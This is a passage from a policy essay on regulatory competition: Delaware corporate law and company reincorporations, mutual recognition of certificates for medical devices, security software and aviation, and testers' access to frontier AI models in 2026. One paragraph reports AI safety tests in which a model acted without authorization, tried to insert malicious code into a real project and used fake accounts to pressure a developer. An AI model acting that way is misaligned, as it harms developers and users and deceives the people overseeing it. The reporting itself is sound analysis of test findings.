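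Pennsylvania provides some evidence for both sides. Its law made failed bidders hand over profits from selling their shares, and share prices fell when the state adopted it. Institutional investors then pressed managers to opt out, and most of the state's listed companies did. Shareholders could protect themselves, as Winter had predicted, but only because the law let companies opt out and large investors organised.

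Romano herself concludes that competition has not worked well on takeovers, but she blames local politics more than the market for charters. A big employer facing a hostile bid could often persuade its home state's legislators to pass a law protecting it. Delaware acted later than most states and passed a milder law. Few of the companies incorporated there had many employees in the state, and they included bidders as well as targets, so no single company had much influence. A country that hopes to certify AI might be in a similar position to Delaware if it had many foreign clients, but it would find it harder to be strict with one large developer that employed thousands of its voters.

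### Do states really compete?

In 2002 Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that states other than Delaware hardly compete for companies at all, contrary to what Cary and Winter had both assumed. The other states had not introduced high fees or courts like Delaware's, they had little to gain from attracting companies, and their officials showed little interest in doing so. Bebchuk and Cohen's figures partly support this argument, since most companies incorporate either in Delaware or in their home state. If Kahan and Kamar are right, Delaware has less reason to please either managers or investors, because neither has many alternatives.

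Romano replies that states compete defensively, by trying to keep the companies they have. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held a group of directors liable for approving a merger without informing themselves properly, when insurance for directors was already becoming scarce and expensive. By 1987 thirty-five states had reduced directors' liability. Most followed Delaware, which let shareholders decide whether to limit it, rather than Indiana, which had gone further. In several states, the official record shows that legislators acted to stop local companies from moving to Delaware.

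Nevada competes more openly. It has a specialised business court and higher fees than most states, and a reform in 2001 made directors and officers of Nevada companies much harder to sue. Michal Barzuza argues that the state deliberately attracts managers who want lax law. She and David Smith found that Nevada companies had to correct their published accounts more often than similar companies in Delaware. Larry Ribstein suggested that this may be because Nevada attracts small, young companies that can't afford Delaware's lawsuits or the systems that would catch accounting errors. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (Eldar 2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada lowers share prices. Nevada may therefore suit some companies' shareholders as well as their managers, although the accounting corrections are a reason for suspicion.

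Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, considers the federal government Delaware's real rival. The legal scholar Jones (2006) points out that Congress can replace state company law whenever it chooses. Congress has taken over parts of that law after scandals. For example, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 led to new requirements for independent directors. On Roe's account, Delaware can be only as lax as the federal government will tolerate. Romano objects that no evidence could disprove this, because Roe could say that Congress approved of any law it left alone.

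That is a fair criticism of the strongest version of Roe's theory, but Congress can still override state company law, much as a port can detain a ship. Congress uses its power much less often than ports use theirs, so states have a lot of freedom between scandals. Federal law might not be better for shareholders either. Romano notes that managers are well organised in Washington too, and that federal takeover proposals in the 1980s mostly aimed to restrict bids. Congress could also override state laws on AI, including Illinois's compulsory audits.

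### The departures from Delaware

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk that Tesla had valued at up to $56 billion. Musk told other companies to leave the state, and Tesla moved to Texas that June. Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?* explains that companies were considering states where statutes define directors' duties more clearly and directors are less likely to be personally liable.

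Delaware responded in March 2025 with SB 21, a law on conflicts of interest, particularly in deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Suppose a founder with 40 per cent of a listed company sells it a private business worth $200 million for $300 million. The founder gains $100 million on the sale but loses $40 million as a shareholder, and the other shareholders lose $60 million. SB 21 protects such a deal from lawsuits if disinterested directors or shareholders approve it. Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, advise companies to get approval from an informed committee of these directors, from disinterested minority shareholders, or from both. Either is now enough for most deals, whereas Delaware's courts previously required both before relaxing their scrutiny.

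The law firm Potter Anderson, which defended SB 21 in court for Delaware, says the law's supporters stressed the need to keep the state's lead and protect its franchise revenue. According to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026), lobbying by private equity firms also helped the law pass. A shareholder in Clearway Energy challenged the law, and Delaware's supreme court unanimously upheld it in February 2026. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) reports that the court also allowed the law to remove claims that had arisen before it passed.

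This last part of the ruling is a problem for Winter's argument. Investors can pay less for shares if the law is weak when they buy, but those who bought under Delaware's older law had already paid for a right to sue that the state later took away.

Delaware's rivals changed their laws as well. Texas had opened a specialised business court in 2024, and in May 2025 it let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. At a company worth $100 billion, shareholders might need $3 billion of stock to bring a case. Nevada also amended its law that year. Companies now move because of rules, and states write rules to influence those moves, so both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race hold, even if they did not when Kahan and Kamar wrote.

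The number of companies leaving Delaware is still small. *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, 2025), a study from the shareholder advisory firm Glass Lewis, counted 18 that proposed leaving in the 2025 season of shareholder meetings. Thirteen chose Nevada and two chose Texas. At least eleven companies had proposed moving to Delaware by the middle of the year.

Texas did better in 2026. According to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026), another twelve large public companies left Delaware in the first half of the year, most of them for Texas. Daily Journal's *The Race for Corporate America* (2026) counted 29 announced moves to Texas and Nevada from all states by the middle of the year, compared with 36 in all of 2025. One was the move of ExxonMobil, a descendant of Standard Oil, from New Jersey. Delaware still has more than half of America's public companies,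 and its governor's office said the number of businesses incorporated there rose from 2.1 million in 2024 to 2.2 million in 2025. That total counts a tiny private company the same as Dell, which moved to Texas in 2026, so it is a poor guide to whether Delaware is keeping its most valuable clients.

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) found that a founder or another shareholder controlled the substantial majority of companies that proposed to leave between January 2024 and March 2026. This pattern fits Cary's theory better than Winter's, with controlling shareholders taking the place of Cary's managers. Michael Dell has most of the votes at Dell, so the approval of its move is little evidence of what the other shareholders wanted. SpaceX, which Musk controls, was already a Texas company when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, so its new investors could at least take Texas law into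 account before they bought.

Votes at companies without a controlling shareholder are better evidence of what investors want. *DExit* (2026) describes three such companies, not all from Delaware, that proposed moving to Texas that year. Shareholders approved two of the moves and rejected the third. This suggests that investors will accept some moves and block others, though the votes were not only about Texas law, because the companies had proposed different governance rules. Some investors may also agree that Delaware had allowed too many lawsuits, whose costs fall on all shareholders.

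### What an AI venue could copy

A small country that wanted to certify AI could copy some of what made Delaware successful. It could set up a specialist tribunal to hear disputes over certificates and publish the reasons for its decisions, so that developers and buyers would learn what the country's standards meant in practice. If certification also brought in a fifth of the government's revenue, the country would have a lot to lose from a scandal, as the well-paid certifier does in Strausz's model.

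But because Delaware depends on fees, its promises are most credible to those who can take their fees elsewhere. When controlling shareholders threatened to move their companies to other states, Delaware reduced the rights of minority shareholders, who could sell their shares but could not move the company. An AI venue that relied on developers' fees would face similar pressure if a few large developers objected to a strict ruling. Buyers of certified systems would have less influence unless enough of them stopped accepting the venue's certificates.

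Shareholders also have protections that people affected by AI usually lack. They can read the company's charter, vote on a move to another state and sell their shares. Even so, fifty years of research has not settled whether competition between states serves them well. An applicant whom Sift rejects probably never learns which country certified it, and cannot vote on Calder's choice of venue. No share price falls when the venue relaxes its tests.

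## Mutual recognition of certificates between countries

A company with a Delaware charter can do business in all fifty states, because the other forty-nine accept the charter whatever they think of Delaware's law. Mutual recognition can give certificates the same reach, so that a product that passes an assessment in one participating country can be sold in all of them. Under World Trade Organization rules, members should accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as good as their own. It is hard to find out whether the procedures are as good, and to remain able to refuse the results if the procedures get worse.

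### One test for ten markets

Suppose ten countries require a certificate for hiring tools, and each assessment costs £20,000. Calder would have to pay £200,000 to sell Sift in all ten, and most of the later assessments would repeat the first. If the countries recognised each other's certificates, it would pay only £20,000. The saving matters most to small developers, who might otherwise sell only at home.

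The problem with mutual recognition is that it can let unsound tools into more markets. Suppose that assessors in nine of the ten countries fail an unsound tool with probability 0.9, and assessors in the tenth fail it with probability 0.3. Without recognition, a developer that applied everywhere would get an unsound tool into 1.6 markets on average (9 × 0.1 + 0.7). With recognition, it could apply in the lax country alone and have a 70 per cent chance of entering all ten markets, an average of seven. If it could try the other nine countries after failing there, the average would rise to 8.8.

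If all ten countries were equally strict and each developer had one attempt, recognition would not change the average number of markets an unsound tool entered. That average would be one either way, though with recognition a single mistake would reach all ten countries at once. The rest of the danger comes from letting developers choose which country certifies their tool and try again if they fail. The lax country also has little reason to improve, because it keeps the whole fee while about nine-tenths of the harm happens abroad.

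### Breast implants and an invented hip

European countries have recognised each other's certificates for medical devices since the 1990s. Medium- and high-risk devices needed a certificate from a notified body, and manufacturers could use a body from any participating country. They could then sell the device in 32 countries (the EU's members, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Switzerland and Türkiye). According to a 2025 evaluation by the European Commission, countries differed widely in how they chose and supervised notified bodies, and the bodies differed in how closely they examined manufacturers' clinical evidence.

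Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, told its notified body that it used medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled many of the implants with industrial silicone. Nobody tested the implants in a laboratory, and auditors always announced their visits. The fraud came to light in 2010, after France's regulator noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) estimates that up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 40,000 in Britain and 30,000 in France. In 2014 an EU scientific committee found no convincing medical reason to remove intact implants, so the fraud probably injured far fewer women than received the implants.

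PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, rather than an obscure assessor sought out in a lax country. European law let notified bodies visit factories without warning, but according to the Commission they had never used this power. A body that began to do so might have lost clients to dozens of rivals that announced their visits. If so, competition kept standards from rising, as Vogel and Kagan feared it might. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless there were signs of a problem.

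The United States does not accept European certificates for medical devices, and this protected some American patients. BMJ (2012) lists the PIP implant and the ASR, a metal hip that its maker later recalled, among devices that Europe approved and the US Food and Drug Administration rejected. However, another version of the ASR reached American patients through a quicker procedure. Refusing European certificates also meant that Americans had to wait several years longer than Europeans for some innovative devices.

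In 2012 the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how easy it was to find a lenient notified body. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) carries the journal's own account. Reporters invented a metal hip, the Changi TMH, modelled on one that had been recalled. Its file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. The reporters then asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotations. The bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at a Czech body said it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and a Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed.

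Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval. One body's fee depended on whether the device passed. This is worse than the ordinary issuer-pays arrangement, in which Calder pays Northgate whatever Northgate decides.

No body issued a final certificate. The Hungarian Government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reports that Hungary's notified bodies had not certified the hip, signed a contract or made an offer. This doesn't contradict the remark that clients rarely fail. The fourteen bodies that reporters picked are not a representative sample of the more than seventy then operating, so the test is weak evidence about the typical body. But a manufacturer needs only one lenient body to enter the whole market, and the reporters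 had little trouble finding candidates.

### From too many assessors to too few

In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, the notified bodies' association, Team-NB, blamed part of the problem on the number of bodies, which had almost doubled as more countries joined the system. The association made its voluntary code of conduct compulsory for members. A lenient body could still avoid the code by not joining, much as a shipowner can use a classification society outside the main association.

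Governments also began to audit one another's notified bodies. By May 2014, teams of officials from several countries and the Commission had audited at least one body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. They found between 5 and 20 failings in each body, and major failings in about half of the countries. The most common problems were poor evidence that staff were qualified and superficial reviews of clinical data. Of 22 bodies examined in the first year, only five had ever made an unannounced visit to a manufacturer. Another fourteen had reserved the right to make such visits, for example in their contracts, but had never made one.

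In response to the audits, national authorities suspended some bodies or limited their work, and made some reassess every certificate they had issued. One body lost its designation. From late 2013 a country could no longer designate a notified body without a joint assessment, and one of the first five assessments under the new rule ended in a refusal. The European Commission's *PIP Action Plan* concludes that the assessments helped countries interpret the rules in the same way. The Commission was judging its own programme, but the number of failings suggests that national authorities had missed or tolerated many problems when they worked alone.

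The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 in the years 2000–2010 to the 58 counted in Clinica's *More Notified Bodies Bite The Dust*, whose headline included the question of whether products were any safer. A law adopted in 2017 then required every body to apply for designation again under stricter rules. Designation has taken 1,041 days on average, nearly three years. By March 2023 there were only 39 bodies, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), and manufacturers could not get new certificates in time. The EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for others.

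The shortage also hurt patients. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) credits the new rules with stronger oversight, but finds that they also reduced the availability of devices and imposed disproportionate costs, especially on small firms and makers of niche products. A manufacturer of a heart device for a few hundred children may decide that recertifying it isn't worth the money. Both strict and lax assurance can harm people, but the harm from an unavailable device is less likely to make the news than the harm from a ruptured implant.

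The shortage has since eased, with 53 notified bodies by early 2026. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the number of certificates grew by 45 per cent in 2025, after doubling in each of the two previous years, and that notified bodies had cut staff because they had less work. Notified bodies that are short of work have more reason to try to win clients. So far, the stricter supervision has mostly been in place while they had long queues, so the next few years will be a better test of it.

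It is hard to tell whether the bodies are now stricter. By February 2026 they had refused 989 of about 31,900 applications under the new device law, or 3 per cent. But when the Commission examined the reasons for refusals, more than half concerned devices outside the body's area of designation, and many others were incomplete applications. Refusals on these grounds do not show that a body rejects unsafe devices. The Commission notes that no major safety crisis has occurred under the new rules, but they have applied only since 2021, and PIP's fraud went undetected for years. Manufacturers still complain that interpretations of the law vary between bodies.

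### Certificates for secure software

Governments use the Common Criteria, a certification scheme, to get evidence that the firewalls and operating systems they buy are secure. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to examine a product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate. The certificate gives an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels mean a more thorough examination, but a product at EAL4 may be no more secure than one at EAL2.

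Under an arrangement from 2000, member countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Such a country has no laboratories of its own to favour, so it ought to want strict ones, but it depends on other members to supervise them.

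The security researcher Ross Anderson complained in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that manufacturers shopped around for the laboratory that would give their product the easiest evaluation, by asking fewer questions, finishing sooner or charging less. Laboratories could in principle lose their licences for this. In 2008 Anderson and two Cambridge colleagues, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch, showed that a thief could tap two widely used card terminals with little more than a paper clip. The payments industry had described the terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but no national authority had certified them and the laboratories' reports were secret. The case shows that a laboratory's evaluation can provide little assurance when no authority has reviewed it. It does not show how common laboratory shopping was, and Anderson's complaint rests on experience of disputed products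 rather than a comparison of laboratories.

In 2014 the members reduced what they had to accept. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency (also called BSI, but unrelated to the British certifier), members recognise certificates only up to EAL2, plus a check on how the manufacturer fixes flaws. They recognise higher levels only if the laboratory followed a *collaborative protection profile*. Governments, laboratories and manufacturers write these profiles together, and each one lists security requirements and matching tests for one type of product, such as a firewall.

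Countries thus accept foreign results when every laboratory has to run the same tests, or when the examination is shallow enough that little depends on the laboratory's judgement. A country may still certify a product at EAL4, but other members need only recognise it up to EAL2, so some manufacturers have to repeat the deeper work elsewhere. A fixed list of tests may also miss a new kind of attack that a good laboratory would have thought of. Countries that know one another's assessors well can recognise deeper examinations. A smaller group of European countries, for example, went on recognising one another's certificates at higher levels, particularly for smart cards, where their laboratories had worked closely together for years.

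### Accepting certificates on conditions

Common test methods should make results more reproducible, as EnterpriseSG argues in support of Singapore's proposed standard. But two laboratories can follow the same method with very different levels of care, so an importing country also has to check their results.

An importing country can check another country's certificates by repeating a few of the tests. In the earlier worked example, about 4 per cent of the strict venue's certificates are wrong, compared with about 23 per cent of the lax venue's. The importing country could retest ten randomly chosen certified systems from each venue, using a test that catches nine in ten unsound systems, and suspend any venue where it finds at least two wrong certificates. It would then suspend the lax venue about 65 per cent of the time and the strict one about 5 per cent. If it retested twenty systems from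 each venue and required at least three wrong certificates for suspension, the figures would be about 82 and 4 per cent.

Ten retests at £20,000 each would cost £200,000 per venue, but ten countries could share the work, as European ports share ship inspections. For AI, the testers would need the version that the venue had certified, because an update might have removed the fault or introduced it. They would also have to choose the sample themselves, because a venue that could pick which of its certificates were retested would presumably choose good ones.

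Peer review is cheaper. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement periodically check the countries that issue certificates, and Europe's joint audits of notified bodies worked on the same principle. Reviewers may go easy on a country whose officials will soon review their own. The Commission's participation probably reduced this temptation in Europe, because the Commission designates no notified bodies itself.

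Published results let outsiders notice what reviewers overlook or excuse. Anyone can look up how often European ports detain Panamanian ships. But under the old medical device rules there were no consolidated European safety statistics, so nobody could calculate how often the devices each notified body had certified failed. The EU's new device database should eventually help. The Commission planned to make the first parts compulsory in May 2026 and to add the part for incident reports later.

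If a country's certification is poor, the others need a penalty they are willing to use. Expelling the country would also punish its careful assessors and leave buyers elsewhere with certificates of doubtful value. Suspending one assessor, or only its new certificates, does less damage, so it is a more believable threat. The agreement should also specify who will recheck the old certificates, since some European authorities had to do this after the joint audits.

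Governments can also suspend recognition for reasons unrelated to the quality of assessors. In May 2021 Swiss manufacturers of medical devices lost their easy access to the EU market because Switzerland and the EU were in dispute over their wider relations, although nobody had found that Swiss assessors were getting worse. A country that fears such a suspension has less reason to invest in strict assessors, since strictness may not protect its access.

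As a last resort, a country can refuse the product itself. European countries could already act against a dangerous device that had a certificate, but in 2012 many of them told the Commission that they only had enough staff to react to problems, not to look for them. Some checked only products whose manufacturers or representatives were registered in their own country. When national authorities tried a joint inspection project, ten countries joined and six produced full reports. The legal power to refuse a product achieves little if nobody inspects it. Port inspectors have an advantage because a ship is large, has to stop in port and loses money while it waits.

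### Grading countries' aviation authorities

A country that recognises certificates from dozens of others can't check every assessor, so it may prefer to judge how well each government supervises them. Aviation has the longest experience of this. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must accept the airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences issued by an aircraft's home country, as long as that country's requirements meet international minimum standards. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has audited governments to check whether they apply the standards. Auditors look at each country's laws, inspectors and licensing system, and ICAO publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, so any penalty has to come from other countries.

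The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation authorities since the early 1990s. Airlines from a country in Category 2, the lower grade, can keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection but cannot add new ones. The rating applies to every airline the country supervises, so even a careful airline faces these limits if its government supervises poorly, which gives it a reason to lobby for better supervision.

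ICAO published a "significant safety concern" about Thailand in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator and made its airlines apply again for their operating certificates. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the higher rating until April 2025. Mexico regained its higher rating in September 2023, a little over two years after losing it.

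Governments will evidently reform their aviation supervision to regain access to a large market, but it is harder to show that the reforms prevent crashes. Fatal accidents are rare, and countries with poor ratings often also have less money for airports and air traffic control, so a fall in accidents could have several causes.

No one puts comparable pressure on the FAA. ICAO audits the United States as well, but no other country is likely to bar American airlines from adding flights. A trusted regulator can spread a mistake further than a weak regulator can, because fewer countries check its work. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with Boeing's own employees doing much of the checking on its behalf, and most other countries relied heavily on that decision. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft before the United States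 did, and regulators in Europe and Canada carried out their own reviews before letting the redesigned version fly.

### Grey lists and black lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, judges how well countries prevent money laundering. Its evaluators come largely from other governments. FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and the country must agree to a plan to correct them. It keeps a "black list" for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran. FATF cannot fine anyone, so it relies on banks, which treat business with listed countries as riskier and more expensive to check.

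Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income. Julia Morse found in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021) that listed countries were quicker to pass the laws FATF wanted. Research on earlier blacklists of tax havens found little consistent effect on their business, perhaps because some of their customers valued secrecy more than respectability, as the owners of shadow tankers do when they choose a flag.

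Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens followed the international rules on identifying clients more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

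The complaint that powerful states grade weak ones has some substance. In 2016 FATF found the United States non-compliant with its rule on identifying who owns companies, but never put it on the grey list. FATF has listed some influential countries, including Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so influence is not complete protection. Still, leaving out the largest offender weakens the case for obeying the list, and a small country may reasonably suspect that it was listed because it was easy to punish.

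In both the shell-company experiment and the test with the invented hip, researchers measured strictness directly by sending every venue a request that it ought to refuse. The shell-company experiment had a much larger sample. Countries could test AI assessors in the same way by submitting a hiring tool with a known bias and counting how many assessors found it.

### Recognition for AI

Within the EU, the AI Act already provides for mutual recognition, because a certificate from one member state's notified body can give access to the whole EU market. The Act also lets assessors outside the EU act as notified bodies, but only if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the same or equivalent requirements. This provision has no effect until such an agreement covers AI. The post-Brexit trade deal between the EU and Britain contains no general recognition of each other's assessments,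 so if Northgate wanted to become a notified body, it would probably have to open an office in the EU, as BSI did in the Netherlands to keep certifying medical devices.

A weaker form of recognition may arise from the Act's sandboxes for developing and testing products. Ahern (2025) observes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that member states hope to attract AI businesses by setting up sandboxes early. If national sandboxes interpret the Act differently, developers may choose the most convenient one, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". A product that has completed a sandbox is not presumed to comply with the law. This limits what a developer gains from a lenient sandbox, but Ahern expects it to make sandboxes less attractive in general. She wants the Commission to issue common rules, but does not propose replacing the national sandboxes with a single European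 one.

For voluntary certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, recognition works through accreditors. Accreditors in most large economies belong to international agreements under which they evaluate one another and treat certificates from one another's approved certifiers as equally reliable. These agreements bind accreditors but not customers or governments, so a Dutch supermarket can still insist on a certificate with Dutch accreditation. A 2008 EU regulation goes further. It allows each member state only one accreditor, forbids accreditors to compete, and normally requires certifiers to use the accreditor in their own country. A certifier could still open a subsidiary elsewhere, but it cannot simply apply to the least demanding accreditor.

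National AI institutes have begun to test models together. In November 2024 they launched an international network, and its American, British and Singaporean members piloted a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1. Later exercises covered models' behaviour in several languages and the safety of AI agents. The institutes learned that small choices, such as a model's settings or how many attempts it gets, can change its score. This is useful groundwork, since countries can hardly accept results they can't reproduce. But the exercises produce no certificates, and no member has to accept another's findings.

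*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal, an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or AI systems. It would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI and audit countries against them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues modelled the organization on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization.

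The import ban would give certification the force that ICAO's audits get from American ratings. It would also protect countries without their own AI testers, because they could rely on the organisation's list. A small country that wanted to sell lenient certificates would risk its access to every member's market, and might lose far more than it earned from the certificates.

Enforcing the ban would be difficult, though. Airports can turn away an aircraft from an uncertified country, but a customs officer can't see whether a washing machine's designers used an uncertified AI system, and software like Sift doesn't pass through customs. Members would have to rely on companies' records of their suppliers, which would also need checking. ICAO also had decades of agreed standards when it began its audits, whereas governments still disagree about what a safe AI system is.

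The objection about powerful states is especially serious for this proposal because the most advanced developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Members could easily exclude a small country with no important developers, but that would achieve little, and few governments would dare to exclude either of the two countries that matter most. Chip controls would be easier to enforce than the import ban because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. But those companies are mostly American or depend on American technology, so the United States could help cut off other countries without much fear of being cut off itself.

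## Access to AI models and evidence of test quality

Testers of frontier AI models usually need the developer's permission, whereas a port inspector in Rotterdam can board a Panamanian ship without asking its owner. In 2026 the American government began to decide which testers could have that permission. Outsiders also have much less evidence about the quality of an AI test than about the quality of a ship survey or a credit rating.

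### Testing by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, examines new models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. It also has few developers to ask. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

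A tester that takes no money from a developer still wants access to its next model. Suppose an institute tests twelve models a year, four from each of three developers, and finds a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose also that if it publishes the finding bluntly, there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer will shut it out for two years. Being shut out would mean losing eight tests, so the expected loss is 0.8 of a test. If the twelve models were spread evenly across thirty developers, the expected loss would be only 0.08 of a test. With three developers, the institute risks losing a third of its work, whereas Bureau Veritas, with its 400,000 clients, would lose little by annoying one shipowner.

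The institute could protect its access without lying, by wording a finding mildly, dropping a test that the developer considers unfair, or agreeing to delay a report. The developer can also punish a tester without refusing access outright, for example by lending it the model for three days instead of three weeks. The tester would have trouble proving that this was unreasonable. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody has agreed what "adequate" access means, and the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

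Some testers want much more access than customers get. *Global Policy*, the testing firm Apollo Research's list of publications, includes a memorandum on the need for "white-box" access, which lets testers study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Research on access can also depend on developers' support. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on the views of 39 experts and had financial or other support from Google.

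A government institute can also be under pressure to keep developers cooperating, even though it wouldn't go bankrupt without them. Its staff accept lower salaries than companies offer, and some probably join to work on models that few others have seen. Its budget is easier to defend if it can tell ministers things they could not learn elsewhere. The British government, which hopes to sell AI assurance abroad, would also be embarrassed if its best-known testers had no models to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A developer that finds AISI difficult to work with could invite one of these instead and still announce that outsiders had tested its model.

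There is no good public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason. Its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 suggest that it can produce findings a developer would not welcome. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But Anthropic itself disclosed details of the tests, so the case doesn't show what AISI would do if a developer wanted a finding kept quiet.

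Developers also gain from AISI's work, which has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A company that stops submitting models may attract bad publicity, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

A government could secure access by law. The EU's AI Office can already demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to help. But RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. An institute without legal powers may therefore get more access than a regulator while it has good relations with developers, but may lose all of it if those relations turn bad.

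### Washington decides who sees a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about it, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for classing a model as a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer such models for government review up to 30 days before release. An unsigned draft had set 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

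Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

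The government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and the department has often done so to control chip sales to China. It had never before used the law to restrict a product for all foreigners worldwide.

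At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI did not want this to become the normal process, according to the risk analysts RANE (2026). Anthropic's models became available again after the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, in a letter described in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. By early August the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but it declined to publish it.

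The restrictions began to affect British testers in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations on 1 September, the first time it had not submitted a model to AISI before release. Similar American testing bodies did get access, according to a *Financial Times* report described in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, released the same week.

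On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the official explanation that American systems had to be secure before partners saw the models. A senior official added that the developers were "American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

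Anthropic appeared to have complied, although both it and OpenAI declined to comment. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it had said that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. It is unclear exactly when the White House made its request. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request caused Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, the White House must have made it several weeks before Politico's report. AISI's test of Astra could still fit the policy if American agencies had already finished with that model.

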